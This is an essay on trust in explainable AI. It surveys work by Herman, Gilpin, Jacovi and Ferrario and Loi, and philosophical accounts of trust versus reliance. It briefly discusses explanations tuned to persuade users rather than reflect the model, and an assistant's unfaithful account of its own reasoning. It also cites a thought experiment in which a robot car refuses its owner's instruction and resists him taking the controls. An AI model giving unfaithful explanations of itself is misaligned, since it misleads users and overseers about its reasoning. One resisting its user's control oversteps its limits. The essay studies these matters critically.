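Herman's warning is about researchers who evaluate explanations by how people respond to them. If people trust explanations that match their expectations, such evaluations will reward agreement with what users already believe, even when they are wrong. Researchers publish the explanation methods that score best, others imitate them, and the bias grows without anyone intending it. Herman reports no experiment that would show how large the effect is, but does suggest how to make it visible. A program that builds explanations looks for the one that minimises some measure of error, and a developer could add the term

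C × Σᵢ (yᵤₛₑᵣ(xᵢ) − yₑₓₚₗ(xᵢ))²

to that measure. Here yᵤₛₑᵣ(xᵢ) is the output that the user expects for case i, and yₑₓₚₗ(xᵢ) is the output that the explanation predicts. C is a number from 0 to 1 for what Herman calls user conviction, the tendency to trust one's own judgment above the explanation.

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 0.9, the doctor expects 0.3, and the rest of the error is the squared gap between the explanation and the model. The best explanation is then 0.9 when C = 0, matching the model, 0.7 when C = 0.5, and 0.6 when C = 1, halfway between the model's estimate and the doctor's. The doctor might find 0.6 the most believable of the three, though it is the least faithful to the model. Herman wants developers to control this trade-off openly. They could also do so by first building the most faithful explanation, such as a tree 40 levels deep, and then cutting it down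 for the reader in a separate step.

Gilpin and colleagues repeat Herman's question of when it is unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade users. Their own rule forbids some ways of increasing trust, so a developer who wanted to follow it would need to know what trust is. They neither define it nor propose a way to measure it. Nor do they argue that the term is vague, as Lipton does. The vagueness is in how they use it, since over the course of the survey they ask "trust" to cover all of the following:

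- the public's attitude to automated decisions, which they link to the "wider acceptance" of machine learning
- something that an explainable model gains from its users
- something "between the user and the model", which some methods aim to create even if the model is not sophisticated
- a result on which explanations "score well", in research on a system that answers questions about pictures
- belief in a system's "accuracy and reasonableness"
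- something that a misleading simplification can increase
- confidence in deep learning systems as a class

A person can have some of these without the others. She may be enthusiastic about deep learning but distrust the program that rejected her mortgage application. A model can even be accurate without being reasonable. The pneumonia model's predictions, for example, fitted the data but would have been an unreasonable basis for treatment.

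The loose usage also makes it hard to tell what the ethical rule forbids. In their classification of methods, Gilpin and colleagues describe, without objecting, explanations that do not represent the underlying decision process but offer some justification for the output to build trust in the system. Whether such an explanation breaks their rule presumably depends on whether users know that it does not represent the process, which Gilpin and colleagues do not discuss. They later warn that an unfaithful explanation can sound reasonable even though the system follows unreasonable rules, which suggests that trust gained this way has little value.

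"Explaining Explanations" lists four kinds of evaluation, none of which measures trust. Researchers can compare an explanation with the original model, test it on a substitute task, check whether it reveals a known bias, or ask people to evaluate it, for example by how well it matches their expectations. If Herman is right, asking people whether an explanation matches their expectations favours persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

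### Trust and recourse

*Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) argues that most existing methods give "inside" explanations, which help developers to debug and validate a system. People outside the field need to know why an output happened and how it could have been different. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can learn this from a counterfactual. After one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian, it took several weeks to find the root cause in the car's software. It is even harder to determine whether the accident could have been avoided, because errors can arise from the way several programs work together.

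Gilpin, Testart and colleagues state that explaining a model's behaviour is generally not enough to build trust. They mention a recruiting program that Amazon abandoned. It had learned to prefer men because most of the applications in its ten years of data came from men, and there was no way to ensure that a modified version would be unbiased. They also cite a classifier that identified images of breast cancer very accurately by detecting the scanner's resolution. These examples support a more modest claim, that shallow explanations can miss faults that come from the data. A complete explanation might well have exposed the scanner problem, and the researchers themselves call for such explanations.

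In their conclusion, they make the more ambitious claim that to "truly trust" AI systems, people must feel confident that they understand how the systems make decisions and that they have recourse, meaning that someone who disagrees with an output can get the system changed. They offer no evidence that people think this way, though someone facing a decision about her mortgage would plausibly want a way to challenge it. Lipton had already complained that interpretability research paid little attention to whether people could contest decisions.

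Including recourse changes what the applicant has to trust. If she can appeal to a bank officer, she depends on the bank to hear her appeal fairly, and she can't learn from an explanation of the model whether it will. She may also need less trust in the model, because she has less to lose from a mistake she can get corrected. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) report a similar argument about transparency from the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt. She argues that people who demand transparency want more control, and that control reduces their uncertainty and so their need to trust. On this view, transparency is better at managing a lack of trust than at creating trust.

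### Why the term stayed loose

AI researchers took the word "trust" from disciplines that use it in different ways. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis in philosophy, describes a 1998 model by Bhattacharya, Devinney and Pillutla, in which trust is the expectation of a good outcome from another party's actions under uncertainty. In simplified form, the model is

trust = Σₐ P(a) × P(good outcome | a)

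where a stands for each thing the other party might do. Suppose a car owner thinks there is an 80% chance that a mechanic will do a repair properly. She expects the car to be safe with 95% probability if he does and 40% if he doesn't. Her trust is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.84.

Kearns contrasts this with the psychologist Roderick Kramer's view that trust is also a social orientation towards other people, and with the view of philosophers who distinguish trust from mere reliance. The accounts disagree about actual cases. For example, parents may lend their car to a teenager whom they half expect to let them down, hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. Some philosophers count this as trust, but the formula would give it a low score. An explanation of an AI system could change the score by changing a user's estimate of how likely the system is to be right. It is much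 less clear how an explanation would affect a social orientation, or trust that does not depend on expecting a good result.

Researchers also differ on what is being trusted. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction from trusting a model, while others mean trust in the company that built the model. Duenser and Douglas point out that someone may distrust a company because of its values and still trust one of its products, or the regulations it has to follow. An explanation of how the model works can at most help people judge the product, not the company or the regulations.

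Knowles and colleagues tried to map the variety by classifying publications according to five questions: who trusts, in what, on what basis, with what goal and for what benefit. Each question has three possible answers. The person who trusts may be a user, someone subject to the system's decisions, or a controller such as a developer or regulator. The object of trust may be the technology, an organisation, or structures such as laws and sanctions. The scheme therefore allows 3⁵, or 243, combinations, though Knowles and colleagues do not claim to have found an example of every one.

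Knowles and colleagues applied the scheme to papers from 2018 to 2021 at a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They found that 57 papers, or 24.3% of the total, discussed trust in connection with AI, but only four did so in depth. They had to infer what many of the others meant by trust, because the researchers had no common vocabulary and may not have realised that others used the word differently. Papers on transparency mostly dealt with users who come to trust a technology by understanding it, while papers on fairness often dealt with whether the people affected by a system trust the organisation behind it. Knowles and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to compare findings across such different kinds of trust.

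Most of the claims about trust concern explainability. Duenser and Douglas took 172 papers that discuss trust from a wider review of work on responsible AI and sorted them by the ethical principle under which the subject came up. They placed 108 under transparency and explainability, and no more than 23 under any other principle. The assumption that explanations would "build trust" was common in the papers, which repeatedly used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. Treating the two as the same makes the assumption seem better supported than it is, because evidence that explanations help developers improve a system can be mistaken for evidence that explanations change users' attitudes.

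Explanation was also a more practical goal than trust for engineers, who could build explanations without settling what trust is. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Došilović, Brčić and Hlupić (2018) call a rationale for a model's decision "a requirement for trust" in fields such as healthcare and finance. According to Kearns, they think researchers turned to explanation and transparency as intermediate goals because trust is "hard to formalize and quantify". Herman notes that Ribeiro and colleagues had used the complexity of an explanation as a proxy for its interpretability. A short list of words therefore stood in for interpretability, which itself stood in for trust.

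Researchers who used explanation as a proxy for trust had no agreed definition of trust to check it against. Doctors, by contrast, use blood pressure to judge the risk of a stroke, and they know that it works because they can also count strokes. Formal definitions of trust between people and AI came later, for example in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021).

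## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Philosophers had been debating trust for thirty years when Lipton asked what it was. Most of them distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them, and many think it is appropriate to trust only people or organisations of people. If they are right, no explanation can give anyone a good reason to trust an AI system, because it is neither.

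Philosophers use "reliance" more broadly than psychologists, who apply it only to behaviour. For many philosophers, a doctor who confidently expects a diagnostic tool to be right is still only relying on it, although her attitude comes close to what Lee and See called trust. Those who say that people can only rely on AI mean that confidence is not enough for trust, not that people lack confidence in AI.

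### Goodwill and betrayal

Much of the modern debate began with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which treats trust as reliance on another person's good will. Baier imagines that someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop. People who have no choice but to keep buying there may still rely on the shop after they stop trusting it. They can count on the new security guards to frighten off another poisoner, but a person who behaves well out of fear may still wish others harm. Reliance on other motives often occurs alongside trust, as when customers rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trust him to want them unharmed.

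Trust differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Betrayal is possible only when one person has given another the opportunity to harm her and is confident that he won't take it. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability". The person who trusts knows that the other might wish her harm, or not care about her, but does not expect it.

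Baier treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has some discretion over how to look after C. Parents leave many decisions to a babysitter, but one who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. To be trustworthy, he had to understand the limits of his discretion as well as wish the parents well.

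In 1996, Karen Jones described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes a passage in which she adds an expectation that the other person will be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on them. For Jones, this optimism is an emotional attitude that affects how people interpret events. People who trust a friend, for example, won't readily take the friend's lateness as a sign of disregard for their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones's warning that this "selective interpretation" leaves people who trust open to being fooled.

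Richard Holton argued in 1994 that people can decide to trust. His main example is the trust fall, in which a person falls backwards without knowing whether the people behind her will catch her. For Holton, trust involves taking a participant stance. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes this as the stance one agent takes towards another when praising, blaming or holding them responsible. Kearns summarises Holton's view as reliance plus a readiness to feel betrayed. A shop owner can take the participant stance towards a former petty criminal he hires, even though the man has not yet shown he is reliable.

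### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Baier, Jones and Holton all assume that trust is directed at agents. Nguyen thinks that people can have another form of trust in objects as well as agents. In his definition, a person trusts X to do P if she has an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground to hold her, but she tests each step. On a pavement, she thinks about other things. Nguyen would say that she relies on the ground in both places but trusts it only on the pavement.

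The attitude has two layers. The walker is disposed to accept at once that the pavement will hold, and to deflect questions about whether it will. A strong enough reason can overcome both dispositions, and people can have them to different degrees. Nguyen also allows for a neutral state, "non-trust". For example, a walker on an ordinary hiking path may walk for a while without thinking about her footing, but she will start thinking about it as soon as the path gets bumpy.

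Good reasons for trust do not always produce it. A beginning rock climber may have learned that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still worry about hers halfway up the wall. She relies on the rope with good reason but doesn't yet trust it. Nguyen describes the climber Arno Ilgner's training method, in which beginners repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor until they are bored, then climb a little higher and start again.

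Nguyen accepts Baier's view that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, and argues that people do feel betrayed by objects. He quotes an earthquake survivor, Betty Berzon, who wrote that being betrayed by the ground "feels like the ultimate treachery". People rely on the ground as much after an earthquake as before, so they must have lost something other than reliance. Nguyen argues that people build some objects into their own functioning, much as they do their hands or their memory, and react to an object's failure as they would if their memory started to fail. He does not think that objects deserve moral blame, and he presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others.

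His evidence is mostly quotations, which show that some people talk this way but not how many. He reports that philosophers who work on trust find the phrase "betrayed by the ground" bizarre, and suggests that they have read too much recent philosophy. He also argues that even if such talk is metaphorical, it needs explaining, because people use the metaphor only for certain objects. Farmers depend on the weather, for instance, but seldom say it has betrayed them.

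Kearns builds on Nguyen's account by adding a fourth place to the relation: A trusts B to do X in context C. He used to lend his car to an English friend who had just got an American driving licence. The friend had learned in a quiet suburb, and in San Francisco he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. Kearns still lets him drive alone in the suburb but not in the city. Asking whether Kearns trusts his friend to drive therefore has no single answer. On his account, A trusts B to do X in context C if two conditions hold:

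- A treats B's doing X as a means to one of A's own ends.
- A has an unquestioning attitude about B's doing X in context C.

One could object that "driving in the city" and "driving in the suburb" are different actions, which would make the fourth place unnecessary. Kearns resists this, but on either view, saying only that someone trusts an AI system is too vague. Other philosophers think even three places are too many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Jones later objected that three-place accounts miss a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines.

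### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Several philosophers have concluded that AI is not a fit object of trust. Their reasoning comes down to this:

1. To trust something is to expect it to act out of goodwill, or out of a commitment for which it can be held responsible.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility.
3. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

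Ryan gives the most detailed defence of the view that a machine can only be relied on. He finds that some components of trust can apply to an AI system, since a person can be confident in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. If trust also requires goodwill, the system must be moved by someone's dependence on it, but Ryan argues that its decisions do not matter to it. Programming it to react emotionally would not change this, because it would still feel nothing. If trust depends on commitment instead, it must be appropriate to blame the system, but Ryan thinks that blame belongs to the people who develop and use it.

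On what Ryan calls the rational account, trusting someone is just predicting that they will do as expected. An AI system could easily meet that standard, but Ryan argues that such prediction is only reliance. He uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour but have never trusted him, so he could disappoint them without betraying them.

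The case is persuasive about employers, whose attitudes matter to their staff, but less so about machines. Nobody minds that a thermometer doesn't care whether the patient recovers, as long as it gives the right temperature. A defender of the rational account could say that motives matter when people trust other people, because a person with bad motives may behave differently once the sanctions disappear, and that a thermometer raises no such worry.

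Ryan's examples of things that can only disappoint people are a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the couch. The dog is an awkward choice because many owners would say that their dog is fond of them, and if goodwill makes trust possible, a dog seems to have at least some of it. The case suggests that something can have goodwill without being able to bear blame, so an argument based on goodwill will not always lead to the same conclusion as one based on blame.

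Ryan also restricts his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks. A conversational assistant that drafts contracts, plans holidays and discusses grief does not fit that description well. But his reasons have little to do with how many tasks a system can do, so they also apply to a general assistant if it feels nothing and cannot bear responsibility.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that people may give machines a "quasi trust" because machines can appear to them as something like other people. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, Onora O'Neill's term for the trust that deceivers attract. But people who are deceived do trust the deceiver. If the comparison holds, people can trust AI systems too, and Ryan's argument shows at most that they are mistaken to do so.

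### The phrase "trustworthy AI"

In 2019, a group of 52 experts convened by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to Ryan, the guidelines apply "trustworthy" to the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the wider systems in which people use it. He objects only to calling the technology trustworthy, and would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop it.

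Metzinger, a philosophy professor who had worked on the guidelines as a member of the group, made a similar objection as soon as they appeared. In an extract from *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He is not proud of the guidelines, which he describes as a compromise, but still considers them the best in the world on the subject.

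Metzinger and Coeckelbergh returned to the phrase in 2020, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They call the European emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable", but point out that a government or a company could use a robust, reliable and largely transparent system for bad ends. Their worry is practical as well as verbal, because the public cannot tell from a label on the software who will use it or for what.

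Ryan's main practical worry is that calling a system trustworthy diverts responsibility from its makers. This could happen, but he does not show that it has, and the guidelines he quotes call for mechanisms to ensure "responsibility and accountability for AI systems and their outcomes". A company might equally find it harder to deny responsibility for a product it had advertised as trustworthy.

### Replies to the argument

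Ryan accepts that people feel let down by devices, but thinks disappointment is the only appropriate reaction. He cites Herman Tavani's thought experiment about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and tells Johnny to go through a red light. Johnny refuses, and resists when Tavani tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to speak of betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no freedom to do anything else.

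Nguyen and Ryan disagree less here than they seem to. Neither thinks that objects deserve moral blame. Nguyen argues that when a trusted object fails, people feel a shock that goes beyond disappointment because they had stopped questioning the object and built it into what they do. Ryan sorts every attitude into trust or reliance, so he has no separate category for this one. In another sentence that Ryan quotes, Jones wrote that between trust and distrust lie "various forms of relying on and taking for granted". Taking something for granted sounds much like Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, so part of the dispute is about whether to call it trust.

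People may instead be trusting the makers. Ryan agrees that this is possible, saying that eBay users rely on the auction site's algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud. According to Nguyen, Sanford Goldberg holds a similar view, that a person whose phone fails is really reacting to the manufacturer. Nguyen objects that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what the rope has been through, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. Nguyen's second objection is that the developers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work.

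The second objection limits what trust in the makers can achieve, because a company may mean well and still not know when its model will fail. That ignorance doesn't by itself free the company of responsibility. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash that its own software had caused. He seems right, because a company can choose not to sell a product whose behaviour it can't predict. A user can therefore hold the makers responsible for a system and still need evidence about the system itself before depending on it.

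A deeper reply is that trust between people does not always depend on goodwill. Nguyen repeats O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill from her. This is a problem for Baier, but others can still deny that AI can be trusted, because the doctor has taken on professional commitments. Katherine Hawley explains trust as believing that someone has made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. On her account, machines still cannot be trusted, because they make no commitments.

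Nguyen's toddler, who eats whatever his father hands him, is a harder case. He is unlikely to attribute goodwill or a commitment to anyone, yet few people would deny that he trusts his father. A defender of the argument could answer that the toddler's trust is appropriate because his father really does have goodwill, whether or not the toddler knows it. Trust in AI would then still always be misplaced, but the argument would no longer show that it is impossible, because a person could trust without expecting goodwill.

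### A shelf, a navigation app and a conversational assistant

Suppose that a shelf collapses under its books, and that a navigation app sends a driver to a bridge that closed a month ago. Suppose also that a conversational assistant tells a traveller that she doesn't need a visa and gives its reasons. The airline refuses to let her board. When she complains to the assistant, it apologises and explains where it went wrong. The accounts classify the three cases as follows:

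| Account | Shelf | Navigation app | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | Reliance | Reliance on the app, perhaps trust in the company | Reliance, unless the assistant has good will |
| Jones | Reliance | Reliance on the app, perhaps trust in the company | Reliance, unless her dependence moves the assistant |
| Holton | Reliance | Reliance on the app, perhaps trust in the company | Trust, if she holds the assistant responsible, though perhaps misplaced |
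| Nguyen | Reliance | Trust, if the driver follows it without question | Trust, if she acts on its answers without question |
| Kearns | Apparently trust | Trust in some driving conditions | Trust on some subjects |

In Nguyen's own example, he would be "deeply annoyed" if his shelf collapsed but would not feel betrayed, because a shelf is not part of how he functions in the way that a car's steering or a computer mouse is. Yet he presumably never questions that it will hold his books, so by his definition he seems to trust it. He could reply that he is in the neutral state, ready to question the shelf as soon as it creaks, but many drivers would question their steering just as readily if it made a strange noise. The definition probably needs a further condition about how closely a person has integrated the object into how they function. Kearns's two conditions do not supply one, because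 the owner seems to meet them just by wanting the shelf to hold the books and not questioning that it will.

For Baier and Jones, it matters why the navigation app was wrong. If the company had stopped updating its maps to save money and kept quiet about it, drivers could fairly complain about the people responsible, who knew that others were counting on them. If the bridge had closed only ten minutes earlier, drivers would have no reason to doubt anyone's goodwill. For Nguyen, the reason for the mistake matters less than how the driver was using the app. She was relying on it without trusting it if she was checking each turn against the road signs, but she trusted it if she was following it while thinking about something else. In that case, the closed bridge may make it hard for her to trust the app again.

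The assistant is the most difficult case, because it produces the words that people use to repair trust. A friend's apology is evidence of goodwill, since people often apologise because they care. An assistant trained on human writing could produce the same words whether or not it cared, so its apology is much weaker evidence. Its explanation of the mistake may also be unfaithful, as Claude's account of how it added numbers was. Still, the traveller may reproach the assistant, accept its apology and give it another chance. She would then be taking something very like Holton's participant stance, though Ryan would say that the assistant can't be held responsible. Only the company could be held responsible for the missed flight.

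### What an explanation could do on each account

If trust requires goodwill, no explanation can reveal goodwill in a system that has none. An explanation can still help people decide when to rely on the system. A driver who learns that her navigation app detects closed roads from the movements of other drivers' phones will know to be careful about relying on it where there is little traffic. An explanation can also reveal something about the people behind the system. If the driver learns that the app chose a longer route to take her past a shop that pays the company for visitors, she knows that the company does not always put her interests first.

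The company's motive for explaining matters too. A company that explains its system because it knows that customers depend on it responds as Jones expects a trustworthy person to. A company that does so only because the law requires it resembles Potter's employer. Both could publish the same explanation, so customers can't judge the company's goodwill from the text alone. Jones's remarks on selective interpretation also suggest that people who already trust a company are likely to read its explanations charitably, so when they respond well to an explanation, their trust may be the cause of that response rather than its result.

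Holton's account suggests a different role for explanations. Someone who asks a friend why he broke a promise wants him to justify himself, and a list of the causes of his behaviour would not satisfy her. Feature weights are such a list. They become part of a justification only if a person adopts them, as a bank officer does when she tells an applicant that his debts were too high and that she stands by the decision. The applicant can then argue with her, and hold her responsible if the reason was bad.

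For Nguyen, someone who asks why a system gave a particular output has stopped taking that output for granted, at least for the moment, so the request itself is a sign that trust is missing or weakened. Accounts that treat trust as reduced monitoring lead to a similar conclusion. But Nguyen does not think every question is a sign of distrust. People can investigate something before they trust it and keep asking about it in general terms afterwards. He imagines a researcher who studies how human memory fails and still acts on her own memories without hesitation. A single doubt need not end trust either. Someone who notices that a film-loving friend has made one mistake about a cast can still accept what he says about other films.

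Explanations could therefore be useful early on, while a doctor is deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic tool. They would give her reasons to think it reliable, like the beginner's knowledge that ropes don't break, but she might need months of using the tool before she stopped worrying about it. If she kept critically reading an explanation beside every diagnosis, she would not be trusting the tool in Nguyen's sense. That may be a good thing, because a person who has stopped asking questions is less likely to notice when a tool changes. Nguyen notes that a service such as Google Search can change how it works without its users knowing, and he warns of a new form of gullibility, in which people build technologies into their thinking too readily.

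Kearns proposes treating a system's transparency and explainability as part of the context in which someone trusts it. An explanation could then change where a person trusts a system without changing how much she trusts it overall. For example, a driver who has learned how her navigation app detects road closures may follow it without checking on the motorway, where thousands of phones are sending it data, but check every turn on a mountain road at night.

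## Whether an explanation can justify trust

An explanation can raise a doctor's trust in a diagnostic tool without giving her a good reason to trust it. She might trust the tool more just because the explanation has a friendly tone or confidently describes a process the tool doesn't use. To justify her trust, the explanation has to give her good reason to expect that the tool will do what she needs.

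### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi et al. start from a common definition of trust between people, in which one person trusts another if she expects him to look after her interests and accepts that what he does could harm her. They also require this vulnerability for trust in AI. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable because a borrower with a good score may still default. To trust the system, she must see default as bad for her and as possible but not certain. If she perceives no risk, by their definition she does not trust the system, however highly she thinks of it.

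Many experiments do not meet this condition. If researchers ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task whose answer they already know, the responses measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi et al. examined the seven data sets in ERASER, a collection of tasks for research on interpretable language processing. They judged that only two or three had tasks that were both laborious enough for people to depend on a model and serious enough for its mistakes to matter.

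People trust, on this account, in order to anticipate what a system will do. To say what they anticipate, Jacovi et al. borrow the idea of a contract from philosophers, including Katherine Hawley. A contract is any stated behaviour that a person counts on, such as accuracy, equal treatment of different groups or protection of private data. It applies in a particular context, since a tool may be accurate for patients like those in its training data and inaccurate for others. Hawley's account rules out trust in machines, which make no commitments, but Jacovi et al. assign the obligation to the developer. Their main definitions are:

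- A model is **trustworthy** to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it.
- A person **trusts** a model to a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions.
- Her trust is **warranted** if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to maintain the contract could change her trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.
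- She **distrusts** the model if she perceives it as untrustworthy to the contract and therefore does not accept vulnerability. Her distrust is warranted if the model's actual shortcomings cause it.

Trust in an excellent model can be unwarranted. A developer with a large budget may pay for both an accurate model and an attractive interface. If a doctor trusts the tool because of its interface, she is lucky that the model is accurate, because she would have trusted a poor model with the same interface just as much.

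### Where explanation enters

Jacovi et al. describe a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it scores loan applicants and is correct for 90% of those with salaries and 10% of the self-employed. If the bank sees equal numbers of each, the model's overall accuracy is 50%. An explanation then shows that the model estimates income from payslips alone, so the loan officer can use the score for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest. The model is no more accurate than before, but she can now anticipate when it will be right, which is what Jacovi et al. mean by trusting a model to be correct.

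The loan officer could have learned much the same thing from a table of error rates by type of employment, without any explanation. Jacovi et al. allow for this by distinguishing two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when the patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The payslips give the loan officer an intrinsic reason to limit her trust, and the error rates give her an extrinsic one.

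Intrinsic trust requires that a person understand the model's true reasoning, which takes a faithful explanation, and that this reasoning match her prior idea of how to make such a decision well. A small decision tree for a specialised medical problem might be easy for anyone to follow, but it would give a layperson no intrinsic trust, because she doesn't know what good reasoning about the problem looks like. The prior idea can be modest, though, since even a layperson can see that the number of commas in a report should not affect a diagnosis.

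Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation. Its test cases must resemble those the person will face, and its measure of success must match the contract. For example, a model with high average accuracy may still discriminate by race, so testers would have to compare its performance for different groups.

Once a contract is stated, Jacovi et al. can identify three purposes for explanations, which are to make a system more trustworthy, to increase trust in a trustworthy system, or to increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. The explanation of the wolf detector served the last purpose. Students who learned that the detector used snow had good reason to distrust it as a way to recognise wolves, though they could have trusted it to recognise snow.

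### Changing the model to see whether trust follows

Jacovi et al. describe an experiment based on the definition of warranted trust. Researchers measure people's trust in a model, change the model's real trustworthiness, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Suppose a diagnostic tool is right 90% of the time and doctors rate their trust in it at 80 out of 100. Researchers then degrade the tool until it is right 70% of the time, let the doctors work with it on test cases, and ask them to rate their trust again. A drop to 50 would suggest that much of the original trust was warranted. If the rating is still 80, the doctors are probably responding to something other than the tool's accuracy, such as how it looks on screen.

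Running the experiment with and without explanations would show whether they help the doctors' trust match the tool's trustworthiness. If the degraded tool had started to rely on marks left by the scanner, a faithful image map would highlight them, and the doctors might lose trust before they had seen many errors. An unfaithful explanation might keep describing the tumour's shape regardless of what the tool relied on. Like the attractive screen, it would then support the same trust in a good tool and a bad one.

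The experiment doesn't quite match the definition. A doctor who trusts the tool because of a careful clinical trial won't trust it less if someone secretly degrades it overnight. Her trust was still warranted when she formed it, because the trial would have given a worse result for a worse tool. To test this kind of trust, researchers would have to change the tool before the trial and then show her the results.

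Trust can also respond to trustworthiness and still be too high. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that a causal link between the two does not justify any particular level of trust. If the doctors' trust rating fell from 99 to 95 as the tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, their trust would be partly warranted but hardly appropriate.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

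Ferrario and Loi want trust to be justified as well as warranted, and they define it partly by what people do. They draw on philosophers who see trust as the opposite of supervision. On this view, a doctor trusts a tool if she is willing to rely on it with little or no monitoring, which includes anything she does to check its outputs. She has what they call paradigmatic trust if she also believes that the tool is trustworthy. They illustrate the possibilities with four doctors:

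| | Little monitoring | A lot of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified and warranted belief that the tool is trustworthy** | A trained doctor who has learned the tool's error patterns and discussed its design with the engineers | A careful doctor who finds the tool useful but watches for mistakes that a skilled doctor should catch |
| **No such belief** | An enthusiast who has heard colleagues praise the tool or likes its interface | A newcomer who has never used the tool |

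Only the trained doctor has paradigmatic trust that is both justified and warranted, and only if her belief leads her to monitor the tool less. If a doctor has read about the tool's good test results but would still like to check it, and her hospital doesn't let her, she does not trust it in this sense.

Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability fosters trust in AI if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads people to monitor the system less. "Supports" covers both justifying the belief and causing it. This definition lets researchers study trust by counting how often doctors check an output, as well as by asking them how they feel.

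They then argue that explanations are unlikely to meet this standard for a doctor who uses a medical AI system:

1. An explanation fosters her trust in the system only if it justifies a belief that the system is reliable and, through that belief, justifies less monitoring.
2. Testers can establish how reliable a system is without using explanations.
3. In the clinic, an explanation is mainly useful for examining an output that looks suspicious.
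4. Examining outputs is a form of monitoring.
5. Explanations therefore do not foster her justified trust in the system.

The argument is about what doctors would be justified in doing. Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations may lead some doctors to check a system less, but they would regard that trust as misguided. They also note that explaining one output does not remove doctors' other reasons to monitor the system, such as possible bias in its training data.

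Ferrario and Loi consider whether monitoring a system now can build trust in it later. They argue that explanations can increase future trust only if they help developers improve the system, and that testers must then confirm the improvement by other means. The improved system's reliability then justifies the doctor's trust, regardless of how the developers found the faults.

That reply seems too strict. Suppose a radiologist has looked at 200 faithful image maps and found that the tool always attended to the tumour and never to the marks left by the scanner. This gives her some reason, which she couldn't get from a test score on the old scanner, to think the tool will keep working when the hospital buys a new one. Ferrario and Loi are right that she should not prefer an explainable model tested on a few cases to an opaque one that has succeeded on a much larger and more varied set. But if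 two models had done equally well in the same tests, she could reasonably check the one with reassuring explanations a little less. The argument works best where the tests cover the conditions doctors will use the system in.

Ferrario and Loi think that explanations can foster trust in a doctor and an AI system working together. They imagine an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. An image map then shows that the system relied on pixels far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgment. Because he has monitored the system closely, his patient can trust the pair more. On this view, the public can trust AI in medicine only if it trusts doctors not to trust AI completely.

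Whether the doctor and the system together are more reliable than the system alone depends on which outputs the doctor overrules. Suppose the system is right about 90 patients out of 100. If explanations lead the doctor to correct six of the ten errors and to reject two of the right answers, the pair is right about 94. If she corrects the same six errors but rejects eight right answers, the pair is right about 88, and the patients would have been better off if she had not intervened. Experiments are needed to find out which case is closer to what happens in practice.

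### Whether trust requires an explanation

Some philosophers claim that people can't properly trust a system without some insight into how it works. For example, von Eschenbach (2021) argues that transparency is necessary for trust. But people have long trusted machines they don't understand. Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) mentions heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust it. Doctors also trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

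Kearns makes a similar point about people. Soldiers trust their platoon leader without hearing the reasons for an order, and children trust their teachers without understanding their credentials. These examples show that trust can exist without explanation, but not that it can be justified without one, since a soldier's trust may be only habit. The pacemaker is a better example of justified trust, because the patient has a record of its performance that would have been different if it had been faulty.

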